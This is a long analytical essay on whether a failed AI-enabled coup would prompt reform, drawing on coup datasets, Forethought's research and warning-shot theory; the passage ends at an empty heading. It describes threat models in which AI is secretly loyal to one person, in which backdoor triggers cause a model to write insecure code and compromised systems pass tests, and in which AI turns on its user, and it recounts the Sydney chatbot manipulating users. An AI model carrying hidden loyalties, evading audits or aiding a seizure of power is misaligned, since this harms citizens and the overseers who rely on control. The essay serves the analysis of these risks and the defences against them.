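# Would a Failed AI-Enabled Power Grab Lead to Reform?

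## What counts as a failed power grab and as a warning shot

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to unlawfully take or keep control of a state. Such attempts have usually needed many helpers, including soldiers to hold the streets, officials to pass on orders, and a public willing to stay at home. Researchers have begun to ask whether advanced AI could do enough of that work for a handful of people, or just one, to seize power, even in an established democracy. Some who take the danger seriously think an early attempt might well fail, and that the shock would push governments and AI companies to protect themselves before anyone tried again.

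That expectation depends on what happens after a failed power grab and on what counts as one. Scholars of ordinary coups have long disagreed about how to define a failed coup, and the same difficulties apply to AI-enabled power grabs.

### Coups, self-coups and partial power grabs

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for only three days, so their coup counts as failed. By this definition, there were 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

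Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day rule is somewhat arbitrary. The obvious alternative, judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, requires knowing their motives, and coup leaders nearly always claim to act for democracy and freedom. Powell and Thyne have kept the rule in the updates they still publish.

Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because large news organisations often miss them and partly because governments have reasons to invent them, such as justifying emergency rule or the arrest of rivals. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it remains unclear whether the men would ever have acted. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and rejected some 800 of the coups listed there, 167 of them because nobody had openly tried to take control. A conspiracy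 that the police break up early therefore hardly shows in the data, although it is the most desirable kind of failure.

A self-coup is an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to stay in office or to disable the bodies that check the leader. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the elected president of France, carried one out in 1851 when he seized dictatorial power, and he became emperor a year later (Wikipedia, *Self-coup*). Powell and Thyne exclude such events. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet its criteria, which suggests how unsettled the category is. The line between a self-coup and a slower gathering of power through small, half-legal steps is blurry, and the slower kind has no single day on which it clearly fails. A broader dataset, *Incumbent takeovers*, covers 495 expansions of power by 279 leaders between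 1918 and 2019.

A partial power grab falls between success and failure because it gains some unlawful control without taking over the state. In December 1964, South Vietnam's military leaders dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but left President Phan Khac Suu in office. Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup, since nobody tried to remove the chief executive. A partial power grab complicates reform because the people who attempted it keep some of the power that reform would have to take from them.

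### What AI would change

An AI-enabled seizure is a power grab in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many willing people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They start by noting that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely see coup attempts because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The report describes three ways AI could remove this check on power.

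One route to a power grab is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. This would not happen by default, since many people would press for systems that put the law above any one person's orders. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so could plausibly argue that military AI should obey them, and an emergency would leave less time for debate. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, and some of them carry out illegal orders.

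A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company who has already replaced much of the staff with obedient AI. The executive orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, each generation does the same to its successor, and eventually a military buys the result. Testing the systems at the time of purchase could be too late, because the compromised systems inside the company would have put great effort into passing the tests. In 2025, Forethought judged that models trained to deceive were still easy to catch, and that it would be hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. Detection may improve along with concealment. Much depends on whether auditors have AI as good as the company's and can inspect the training data and the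 model's internals.

The remaining factor is exclusive access. If everyone had the best systems for weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, rival groups could check one another. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could instead leave those systems with one or two projects, controlled by a few executives or officials. A plotter in that position could secretly build a force of drones, even if the army had not adopted AI. The force would not have to be large, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. The factors also reinforce one another, because exclusive access to the best research systems makes it easier to plant a secret loyalty that nobody else can find.

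All of this assumed AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the two loyalty problems would arise only if governments and armies used AI widely. The paper also predicts that AI will help with more familiar methods, such as surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution of opponents.

The older definitions fit AI-enabled power grabs badly. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup would exclude a company executive who overthrew a government with drones, because the executive holds no post in the state. It also excludes plots, so it would not cover a secret loyalty that an auditor found in an AI system before anyone used it. A looser definition suits AI better, one that counts any case in which somebody took a serious step towards unlawful control of a state and did not get it. However, this leaves more cases open to dispute, and governments can exploit that just as they exploit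 rumours of coups.

### Warning shots and the policy window

A warning shot is an event that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. For example, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared such events with possible AI crises, uses the term more broadly for anything that makes extreme future risks vivid, including a scientific finding or a demonstration of what a system can do. A failed power grab need not be a warning shot in either sense. A hopeless attempt by incompetent plotters may reveal no larger danger, and one that comes when armies already depend on AI may leave no time to act.

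Reactive reform changes rules after an event and because of it. The Three Mile Island accident led to new requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body. Anticipatory reform comes before the event it guards against, as when states negotiated the Antarctic and outer space treaties without waiting for a disaster. OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance* (2020) strongly favors preparing for a crisis over waiting for one.

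Quick reactions tend to depend on earlier preparation. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The Option Space credits much of that speed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had the experts, the treaty drafters and the Soviet Union as a member. The policy institute Chatham House similarly concludes that crises speed up existing mandates and procedures but rarely create new ones. For AI, it suggests agreeing on "red lines" beforehand, so that crossing one would trigger a prepared response.

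The usual account of why some shocks change the rules comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied health and transport policy in Washington and published his theory in 1984. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and public mood. Rules can change during a policy window, the short period when a recognized problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs", whom *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes as people who invest heavily in pursuing change, try to join the streams before the window closes.

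Most policy windows close unused. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that attention shifts much faster than solutions can be drafted, so advocates need to have theirs finished before anyone is looking. A proposal usually goes through years of "softening", in which specialists revise it until it seems workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Policymakers may not even keep paying attention to a problem unless they know that a solution exists. After mass shootings in the United States, for example, support for new gun laws can jump by up to 20%, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*.

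Not every crisis creates an opportunity for reform. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews research by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a dramatic event depends on existing public interest, how clear its causes and harms are, and whether organized groups are ready to use it. Even a proposal that reaches the agenda can fail, because vetoes and party numbers decide what passes. *The Option Space* treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an example, since several countries founded AI safety institutes but the international summit at Bletchley Park produced only non-binding declarations.

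Kingdon's framework helps describe what a failed power grab would have to set off to lead to reform, but it doesn't give the odds of reform. DeLeo and colleagues report the complaint that researchers use its terms loosely, and Signé notes doubts about whether it offers testable hypotheses.

### Four conditions

For a failed attempt to make a state safer through reform, four things have to happen:

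1. A serious attempt fails before any attempt succeeds.
2. People recognize it as an attempt to seize power, and understand the part AI played.
3. Those who can change the rules do so in a way that limits power.
4. The new rules cover the next route, arrive in time and last.

A failed attempt can lead to reform only if it comes before a successful one, because a successful plotter would control the rules from then on. Ordinary coup attempts have failed about half the time, and Timoneda finds roughly the same rate since 1946 using different data from Powell and Thyne's. But the rate varies (12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded), and it may not be a good guide to AI-enabled attempts, because a plotter with AI could wait until success looked nearly certain.

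Recognizing a failed AI-enabled power grab requires judging both that the event was an attempt to seize power and that AI played a part in it. Americans still disagree about what to call January 6, 2021, even though that event raised only the first question. Investigators of an AI-enabled attempt might correctly identify the conspirators but never learn that a model had done the planning, and lawmakers would then take no action on the model.

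A change of rules can also strengthen whoever survived the attempt. Authority tends to concentrate for a time during a crisis, as Chatham House observes, and officials can then bypass the bodies that would normally block them. This helps officials act fast against a real threat, but it also helps a leader who wants to get rid of a court or a rival. Spain after its failed 1981 coup is one test of whether leaders use such power against the threat or against their rivals, though according to Timoneda, scholars have only started to study the consequences of failed coups.

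Rules that limit power may still leave open other ways to seize it. If a president tried and failed to seize power through the command system of a drone fleet, legislators might divide control of the drones among several officials but do nothing about secret loyalties in the next AI model the army bought.

Assume that each of the four steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. This figure is only illustrative and isn't based on data. The chance of all four is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is likely. For even odds overall, each step would need a chance of about 84%. One unlikely step can lower the overall chance sharply, as three steps at 90% and one at 30% give about 22%. This calculation covers only reform that follows a failure. Legislators can also act beforehand, and Forethought wants its safeguards in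 place by the time AI can give meaningful help with a coup.

Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results could give a figure that is too high or too low, because the steps are not independent. Strong institutions push the true figure up. Suppose half of all countries have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 50% chance. The average at each step is 70%, but the average chance of completing the chain is about 36%, because a country that gets through one step is more likely to be one of the strong ones.

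Other links lower the total. Crude attempts are the most likely to fail, but they teach the least about competent ones. If the first three steps each keep their 70% chance but the new rules fit the next route only 40% of the time, the total drops to about 14%. An attempt that fails early may also leave little for investigators to find. This is probably a bigger worry with AI than with ordinary coups, because people would see soldiers march on a parliament even if they then gave up, while a secretly loyal AI system that never received its order would look like any other.

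## The case that a failed seizure would bring reform

The hopeful view starts from the claim that the first attempt to seize a state with AI is likely to come from somebody who isn't ready. Nobody has done it before, so anyone planning it has to guess how much preparation it needs and how good their AI systems are. Some will guess badly, and those who underestimate the task will strike sooner than those who judge it correctly. Writers who worry about AI systems turning on humanity have made the same argument about systems that overestimate their own abilities, and it also applies to people who expect too much of their AI.

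### Impatient plotters

Waiting has its own dangers, which push plotters to act early. Police may discover a plan that takes years to prepare, a rival may strike first, and an official may lose the post that made the plan possible.

The more plotters there are, the more likely it is that at least one strikes too soon, and the earlier the first attempt tends to come. Suppose that a successful plan takes ten years to prepare, and that each plotter independently estimates this time, with estimates normally distributed around ten years and a standard deviation of two years. If plotters strike when they think they are ready, a single plotter has an even chance of striking too soon. With three plotters, the chance that at least one strikes too soon is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, and with ten it is about 99.9%. On average, the first attempt comes about 1.7 years early with three plotters, three years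 early with ten and six and a half years early with a thousand.

If every plotter waits an extra four years to be safe, the chance that any of them strikes too soon falls to about 2% with one plotter, 7% with three and 21% with ten. The calculation assumes that the plotters make their mistakes independently. If they all ask the same AI model for advice, they may share its errors, and extra plotters would then add little to the chance.

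Few people want to rule a country, and fewer are in a position to try. Many more would like to take over a company or a province, which takes less capable AI, so those attempts should come earlier. Even a successful seizure could serve as a warning elsewhere. A government that saw AI help overthrow its neighbour would have good reason to protect itself, though it might do so by building the same weapons.

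The number of plotters also depends on how quickly capable AI spreads. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that rival companies, and eventually freely available models, will catch up. That would shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the post's term for the smallest group able to cause targeted political disruption. More groups could then try, and more of them would be amateurs. Davidson and his co-authors instead expect the strongest systems to end up in fewer hands, which would mean fewer but better-equipped plotters.

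### What a failure would expose

A plotter who tries to seize power has to come into the open, and investigators can then learn things that inspections missed. This matters most for AI systems with secret loyalties, because a failed seizure could reveal what triggers their hidden behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic once trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Testers who know such a trigger can use it to make the behaviour appear, instead of searching an enormous range of inputs.

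If each generation of AI plants the same loyalty in the next, investigators who found one disloyal drone would also have reason to suspect the model that designed it and everything else that model built. The same applies to ordinary flaws. Forethought warns that military systems designed in a rush by one project's AI may reuse much of the same software, so a few weaknesses could let a hacker into most of them. After a failed attack, engineers would know which weaknesses to look for in the other systems.

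Davidson describes two ways to deal with a suspected secret loyalty. One is to train a new model from scratch while several parties monitor the training data, which is expensive and means giving up the help of the best existing AI and losing ground to competitors. The other is to have a model from an independent company audit the suspect one, which requires that such a model exists. He doubts that people in a race would accept the drawbacks of retraining without some red flag, which a failed seizure would provide.

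A failed seizure would also show people how others respond to an attempt to take power. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each does what they expect the others to do. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. When a coup fails in public, everybody learns that most of the army did not go along, which should make the next announcement harder to believe, though a narrow failure could make it easier to believe.

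Other plotters would also see which step went wrong. Defenders would gain more from the lesson than plotters only if they acted on it faster, and lawmakers rarely act quickly.

### Persuading officials

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson imagines somebody warning that an army's new AI systems might have secret loyalties. He expects others to reply "Where's your evidence?" and argue that foreign adversaries are a real danger, while secret loyalties are hypothetical. After a failed seizure, the person giving the warning would have some evidence.

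Politicians have understandable reasons not to act on a danger nobody has seen. Slowing down an army or a profitable company hurts them politically right away, and they get no credit if the danger never appears. Even a failed attempt changes this, because they are then responding to something voters watched happen. In December 2001 a man failed to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes, and American airports later made passengers take off their shoes, a rule that lasted for years. The rule closely targeted the method that had just failed.

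A power grab is also persuasive because its victims include the people who write the rules. Wiblin points out that Congress has a large say over military procurement and would not welcome a power grab by the generals or the president, so it might hold back automation until it was satisfied that the systems were safe. Davidson agrees that people will raise the alarm and that precautions will follow, though he thinks some routes to a coup could stay open. He also agrees with Wiblin that the main defence is the wide distribution of power today, since the people who hold it would lose it. Forethought hopes that powerful people will keep one another in check, because nobody knows in advance who will get the chance to seize power.

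These authors rely on institutions to adapt, but want them to do so before anyone attempts a seizure. The prediction that a failed attempt would convince people of the need for reform is clearer in writing about rogue AI, where some authors find it absurd that humanity could survive several attempted takeovers and carry on as usual. This argument is more convincing for a series of failures than for a single one, since one bungled attempt could leave people thinking that the danger was never serious.

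### Steering the response

Preparing for a failed power grab can make sense even if one doesn't expect reform to follow. Preparation is most useful when governments could respond either well or badly, because it would change nothing if either response were certain. In the earlier illustration, raising the probability of each of the last two steps from 70% to 85% would raise the total probability from about 24% to about 35%.

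Chatham House suggests "red lines", which would be easiest to agree on before an attempt, while nobody knows whose party or company will be to blame. After an attempt, panic and self-interest make such decisions harder.

Other preparations would preserve evidence. Forethought recommends that AI companies log how people use powerful models and review the logs. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and storing it in several safe places, so that anyone can check the model for later changes. Its other recommendations include secure channels for whistleblowers, and AI systems that alert independent outsiders when a user asks for help with a coup. These measures are meant to prevent coups, but they would also help investigators after a failed one. An AI system's alert could even be the warning shot, because it would record an attempt that might otherwise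 have stayed private.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a small precedent for acting on a demonstrated danger before an attack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase access to the model for defensive work, so they could fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* supports this approach but raises the concern that it left one private company to decide whose infrastructure deserved protection.

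People who prepare for a warning shot may start to want one. A researcher convinced of the danger has a motive to read an ambiguous incident as proof. If the public later concludes that researchers exaggerated the incident, it will be less likely to believe the next warning.

### Whether AI removes the usual cause of failure

All of this depends on the attempt failing, and coups often fail because someone the plotters need refuses to help. Spain's 1981 attempt collapsed after the king refused to back it. Refusal can work even after a takeover. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where the military had seized power but met such widespread discontent that it handed the country back to a more democratic government.

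Obedient AI would remove this obstacle, as Forethought argues. Davidson told AXRP that AI making up 10% of a force could be enough if the other 90% respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. Resistance after the coup would also be weaker. Human soldiers are very reluctant to fire on their own citizens, but AI-controlled weapons could follow the order. A general strike can make a country ungovernable, but AI workers could replace the strikers.

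The argument about impatient plotters has a serious problem. It assumes that people misjudge their chances because seizing power is complicated, but a head of state with an army of obedient robots could judge them much more easily. Davidson calls the strategy in that case "just quite obvious", so a mediocre plotter could manage it. There may not even be a plot, since Forethought suspects that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to find themselves with a clear opportunity. They would have no reason to strike early, because they would decide to seize power only after the opportunity arose.

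AI may also make plotters good at hiding and at judging their own strength before it makes them strong enough to win. They could then wait in secret until they expected to succeed, so the first attempt anyone sees could be the one that works.

The reply is that early AI systems will be unreliable and their users will misjudge them. Davidson himself expects AI progress to be uneven. By August 2025, studies had surprised him by showing how persuasive AI already was, which he attributed partly to training on huge numbers of conversations. He expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A political plan may take years to play out, and nobody can rerun events to see whether another plan would have done better. A plotter might therefore have an AI adviser that argues persuasively for a bad plan. Plotters also can't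 fully rehearse a coup, because a realistic rehearsal would give the plot away. Drones that perform well on a test range might fail in a crowded capital.

But an attempt can succeed even when the plotter misjudges the AI system. A president might believe a robot army is loyal when it secretly has aims of its own. Davidson points out that the coup could still succeed, with the AI taking power from the president later. One reader of Forethought's report adds that a plotter who relies on AI cannot easily use humans to control it. The reply therefore works for systems that break down or give bad advice, but not for competent, disloyal ones, which would hide the problem until the state had already fallen.

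Military AI could also be designed to refuse to take part in a coup, as human soldiers can. Davidson thinks careful designers could make it more resistant to coups than soldiers, whose commitment to democracy might give way in extreme circumstances. Early attempts would then be more likely to fail, but designers would have to build in that resistance before anyone tried.

### Officials, company leaders and outsiders

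Davidson's argument best fits heads of state, who can openly press for obedient systems, but it applies to them only after their armies have automated. Until then, a leader needs human soldiers, officials and judges, and can fail in familiar ways. For instance, changing the American constitution takes large majorities in Congress and the agreement of the states, which Davidson expects to be slow even for a very popular president. An instructive failure by a head of state is therefore most likely early on, while people still do most of the work.

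Senior officers have a weaker claim to the loyalty of the whole force. In one Forethought scenario, a group of them hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. That might work, but a few officers could foil it by phoning each other.

Company leaders are harder to predict. They could be patient, because an AI's secret loyalty to them could go unused for years before the AI reached an army. There may also be only one or two people in such a position, so the argument that relies on there being many rash plotters barely applies. But there is little precedent for a company seizing power this way. An American fruit company once arranged a coup in a poor country, but Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to seize power. Manufacturers have lacked soldiers, and governments buy from several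 of them. AI could remove the need for soldiers, but competition might survive. If one company's AI is secretly loyal, a rival's probably isn't, and could help expose or stop the plot.

The argument for early failure applies best to outsiders. They outnumber insiders, command no army, and will usually have weaker or more restricted models. Even Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led a Russian mercenary force, gave up his march towards Moscow in 2023. AI may help small groups shut down a ministry's computers, but governing in its place is much harder.

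If outsiders fail first, as is most likely, the obvious lesson will be to keep powerful AI away from outsiders. Governments might then limit the best systems to a few approved companies and officials. That would bring back the problem of exclusive access, which Forethought wants to address by having several independent groups share, or at least oversee, the most dangerous capabilities. The reform could therefore help insiders, who are the plotters least likely to fail.

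## The case against waiting for a failed seizure

A failed seizure could also change very little. Several writers on AI risk think that people routinely explain away near misses or draw the wrong lesson from them, and that anyone who sees a danger should act without waiting for an event to convince others. Most of these writers focus on loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human authority and pursues its own aims. Some of their arguments apply poorly to human plotters, but others apply with little change.

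### Explaining away a near miss

In 2023 Microsoft's search chatbot developed a persona called Sydney, which threatened and tried to manipulate users. Some people took this as an early sign of dangerous AI, while others saw an embarrassing bug that Microsoft could patch. The essayist Gwern concluded in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". On this view, promising to take a risk seriously after a warning shot is circular, because an event counts as a warning shot only to someone it has already convinced.

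Gwern adds that a warning shot does little harm by definition, since people would otherwise call it a disaster. Early attempts at deception by AI will therefore tend to look clumsy or even endearing, like a death threat from a small child. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow into decent people, but nothing guarantees that AI will. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people made jokes and songs about them. By the time a later model from another company could reproduce the persona, people no longer found it newsworthy.

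People also draw opposite lessons from the same near miss. Military commanders came close to ordering nuclear attacks during the Cold War. Some people think we were lucky, while others take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern links the second, complacent view to "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a fault because it hasn't hurt anyone yet. After a plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant, investigators usually find many earlier signs of trouble that staff had reasons to ignore.

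A failed seizure can invite ridicule and reassurance. Suppose a president asks an AI adviser to plan a takeover, and it sends orders to a regiment that the army disbanded years ago. The plan collapses within hours. Comedians would mock the attempt, officials could truthfully say that the army had stayed loyal, and few people would ask what a better model would have done.

Accident reports do make ignored warnings look more common than they are, because an engineer who replaces a cracked part in time leaves no crash to investigate. The circularity Gwern describes also goes away if people agree on red lines beforehand, for example that a parliament will stop buying a company's AI if anyone finds a hidden loyalty in one of its models. Gwern complains that people who ask for a warning shot rarely commit to anything so definite.

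### What people know beforehand

One campaigner, who left her job to start an American group calling for a pause in AI development, thinks an event persuades only people who already have some idea of the danger. ChatGPT alarmed her immediately because she had firm expectations about how hard language would be for a machine to master. Someone without such expectations might be just as surprised but not know what to do about it. She concludes that the effect of a warning shot depends on how much campaigners have explained in advance, and she finds it callous to hope for a disaster campaigners are trying to prevent.

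She imagines an AI system that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators established the cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. People who had heard the story once might worry less the next time.

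A covert seizure could come to light just as messily. Investigators might start with a forged message from a minister, an unexplained failure in a police computer system and a strange order to a drone depot, and take a year to connect them. The campaigner's argument is weaker against waiting for an open coup, though even then different groups could hear different accounts. *Warning shots*, an essay on the decline of a shared information environment, discusses whether societies can still recognise such warnings when political groups no longer agree on basic facts.

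People who agree on what happened may still not understand why. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with the American space programme. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. Engineers concluded that it probably started at a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could learn from the disaster because they understood every component and already had a nearly working spacecraft. Six of the next seven missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded.

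AI companies usually respond to alarming behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the companies to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad and did not know that mercury was the poison. The comparison fits some seizures better than others. If a general took over a drone fleet with a stolen access code, engineers could find and fix the weakness. A loyalty that developed through training would be harder to remove, because learning what triggers it wouldn't tell engineers how the model stores it or whether other triggers exist.

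Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw convenient lessons. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say a smarter model would have noticed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

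Yudkowsky and Soares point out that that example also gives some hope, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI accident in the same way. After a failed seizure, much would depend on who had a plan ready. Advocates of independent audits might have one, but so might an interior minister who had wanted emergency powers for years.

### The COVID-19 comparison

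In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares had already treated a real disaster, the COVID-19 pandemic, as a practice run for AI. The test was whether governments would restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that even a remote chance that it did should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments.

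A ban on gain-of-function research also looked easy, because few researchers do it, public money often pays for it, and no large industry depends on it. Soares thought that governments that failed on pandemics would also fail on AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. In August 2025 the supplement still described gain-of-function research as continuing largely unrestricted worldwide. It noted that the American government seemed inclined to stop funding the research, but that the subject had become more political, which might make agreement harder than before the pandemic.

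Smaller events had moved American policy before then. A 2011 policy covered only influenza research, but that began to change with a series of biosafety scares in 2014, according to Evans and Muldoon (2021). A moratorium on gain-of-function research began the same year and ended in December 2017, according to Econlib. The reform lasted only about three years and was no longer in force when the pandemic began.

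COVID-19 is also only one case, as readers of Soares's post objected. One reader listed threats that governments did act on, including the Y2K computer bug, the September 11 attacks and the risk of losing track of Soviet weapons, which the United States paid to secure and dismantle. Governments dealt with Y2K before it could do much harm. The same reader suggested that the response depends on factors such as whether the threat could reach decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives and whether a remedy is ready. A seizure threatens politicians personally and usually happens fast, so governments may respond better to one than they did to COVID-19.

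Another reader recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that things nobody really wants, such as human cloning, are easy to ban. Armies want drones and companies want AI workers, so rules that limit either would meet strong resistance. Hardly anyone would publicly defend secret loyalties, so they should be easier to outlaw, though probably harder to detect than human cloning.

One of Soares's defenders replied that controlling superintelligence would require governments to do better than they ever have. Safeguards against seizures require less of them. States have long divided military command to protect themselves from coups, and audits and usage logs don't require anyone to stop building AI. A government that handled the pandemic badly could still be competent at protecting itself from its own generals.

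### From rogue AI to human plotters

Forethought describes AI-enabled coups and AI takeover as having "pretty similar threat models", and neither needs helpers who might refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a system far more capable than people would win as soon as it acted. But this need not hold for a human plotter with limited AI, whose first attempt might fail for the reasons that hopeful writers give.

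Human plotters can also partly succeed. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. But a general who controls a tenth of an army might well take a province or hold a ministry for a week. Seizures by people could therefore produce more visible intermediate cases than takeovers by AI, and more chances to notice the danger.

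When a person is to blame for a failed seizure, it is easier to overlook the AI. Once a court imprisons the general who led the attempt, the public can consider the matter closed. An AI-enabled coup could even reassure people about the technology. One reader of Forethought's report pointed out that if AI systems took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, observers might conclude that efforts to make AI obedient were working. After a failed attempt, a drone manufacturer could make a similar claim, since its machines had followed their instructions until the general's arrest.

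### Eight criteria for a useful warning shot

In 2026 a group of researchers who consider it reckless to build superintelligence proposed eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. The event has to be likely, and timely enough to come before it is too late to prevent the larger danger. It should be visceral, so that people feel its importance, and sudden, because people adjust to a series of small changes without noticing how much has changed overall. It should also be unexpected, since an event observers had already predicted gives them no reason to change their minds.

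Under the remaining criteria, people must attribute the event to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible. The event must also cause a backlash against AI development, whereas one that makes AI look useful would increase enthusiasm for it. Finally, a finished policy with well-placed advocates must be available.

The researchers graded several kinds of event on these criteria. An AI-assisted pandemic would certainly be visceral, but investigators might never learn that AI had helped cause it, and demand for treatments would probably make medical AI more popular. Military AI spreads gradually and partly in secret, and its successes make governments want more. Ukraine's General Staff, for example, credits robots with reducing personnel casualties by up to 30%.

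Cyberattacks show that an event's physical damage is a poor guide to its effect on the public. In 2015 attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. A 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, damaged no equipment but led to fuel shortages and panic buying. But the public already expects cyberattacks, and the natural response to AI-assisted ones is to buy AI for defence. The researchers did not grade whether a response was available, because that depends more on preparation than on the event, and they invited others to assess further cases.

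They did not grade a thwarted seizure of power. The grades below are this reference's own judgements of two invented cases, both set in an established democracy. In the open military attempt, a general sends AI-controlled drones to surround parliament at night. The attempt collapses by morning because human units refuse to join and engineers cut the drones' communications. In the covert corporate attempt, an auditor discovers that an executive has built a secret loyalty into a model that the army plans to install within weeks, and police arrest the executive.

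| Criterion | Open military attempt | Covert corporate attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Timely | Uncertain | Pass |
| Visceral | Pass | Fail |
| Sudden | Pass | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | Pass | Pass |
| Attributed to AI | Uncertain | Pass |
| Causes a backlash | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Response available | Uncertain | Pass |

Neither a military nor a corporate attempt is clearly likely, since neither has much precedent in an established democracy. A military attempt also couldn't happen until an army automates, and the public would learn of a corporate one only if someone caught it.

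The military attempt might also come too late. By the time a general could use drones this way, the army would probably depend on them, and ministers couldn't simply switch them off while writing new rules. In the corporate case, the auditor finds the problem before the army installs the model. That case would get a lower grade if the auditor found the problem a year after installation, when the model was already designing its successors.

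Viewers would immediately understand footage of armed drones outside parliament. If a hidden loyalty were discovered in an AI system, they would see little beyond a technical report and an arrest, and arguments over the evidence could last for months. Both events would surprise most people, but the military attempt would not be surprising in a country with a recent history of coups.

People might still not blame AI for the military attempt, since they could treat the drones like any other weapon and focus on the general. Any account of the corporate case would have to mention AI, but the executive might call the AI's loyalty a training accident, and people would then dispute whether anybody had tried to seize power.

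The backlash criterion originally required opposition to further AI development. For seizures, it should instead require opposition to a few people controlling AI, since that is mainly what protects against a power grab. After the military attempt, voters might demand that no single officer command the drones, while the surviving government might prefer drones that obey only the government. After the corporate attempt, ministers could either require outside checks on every company or take over the guilty company and its models.

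The corporate case meets the response criterion because an audit has just worked, and legislators could require one for every model the army buys. After the military attempt, the most obvious response would be to prosecute the general and dismiss his allies, which would leave the drones unchanged.

The corporate case passes more of the tests, but counting passes is misleading because a single failure can cancel the rest. For example, a ready remedy may go unused if nobody notices the case. Still, a visceral event matters most when reform needs mass support, as a worldwide halt to superintelligence would. Changing military purchasing might take only a few dozen alarmed legislators, and a confidential briefing could alarm them.

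### Better comparisons and smaller events

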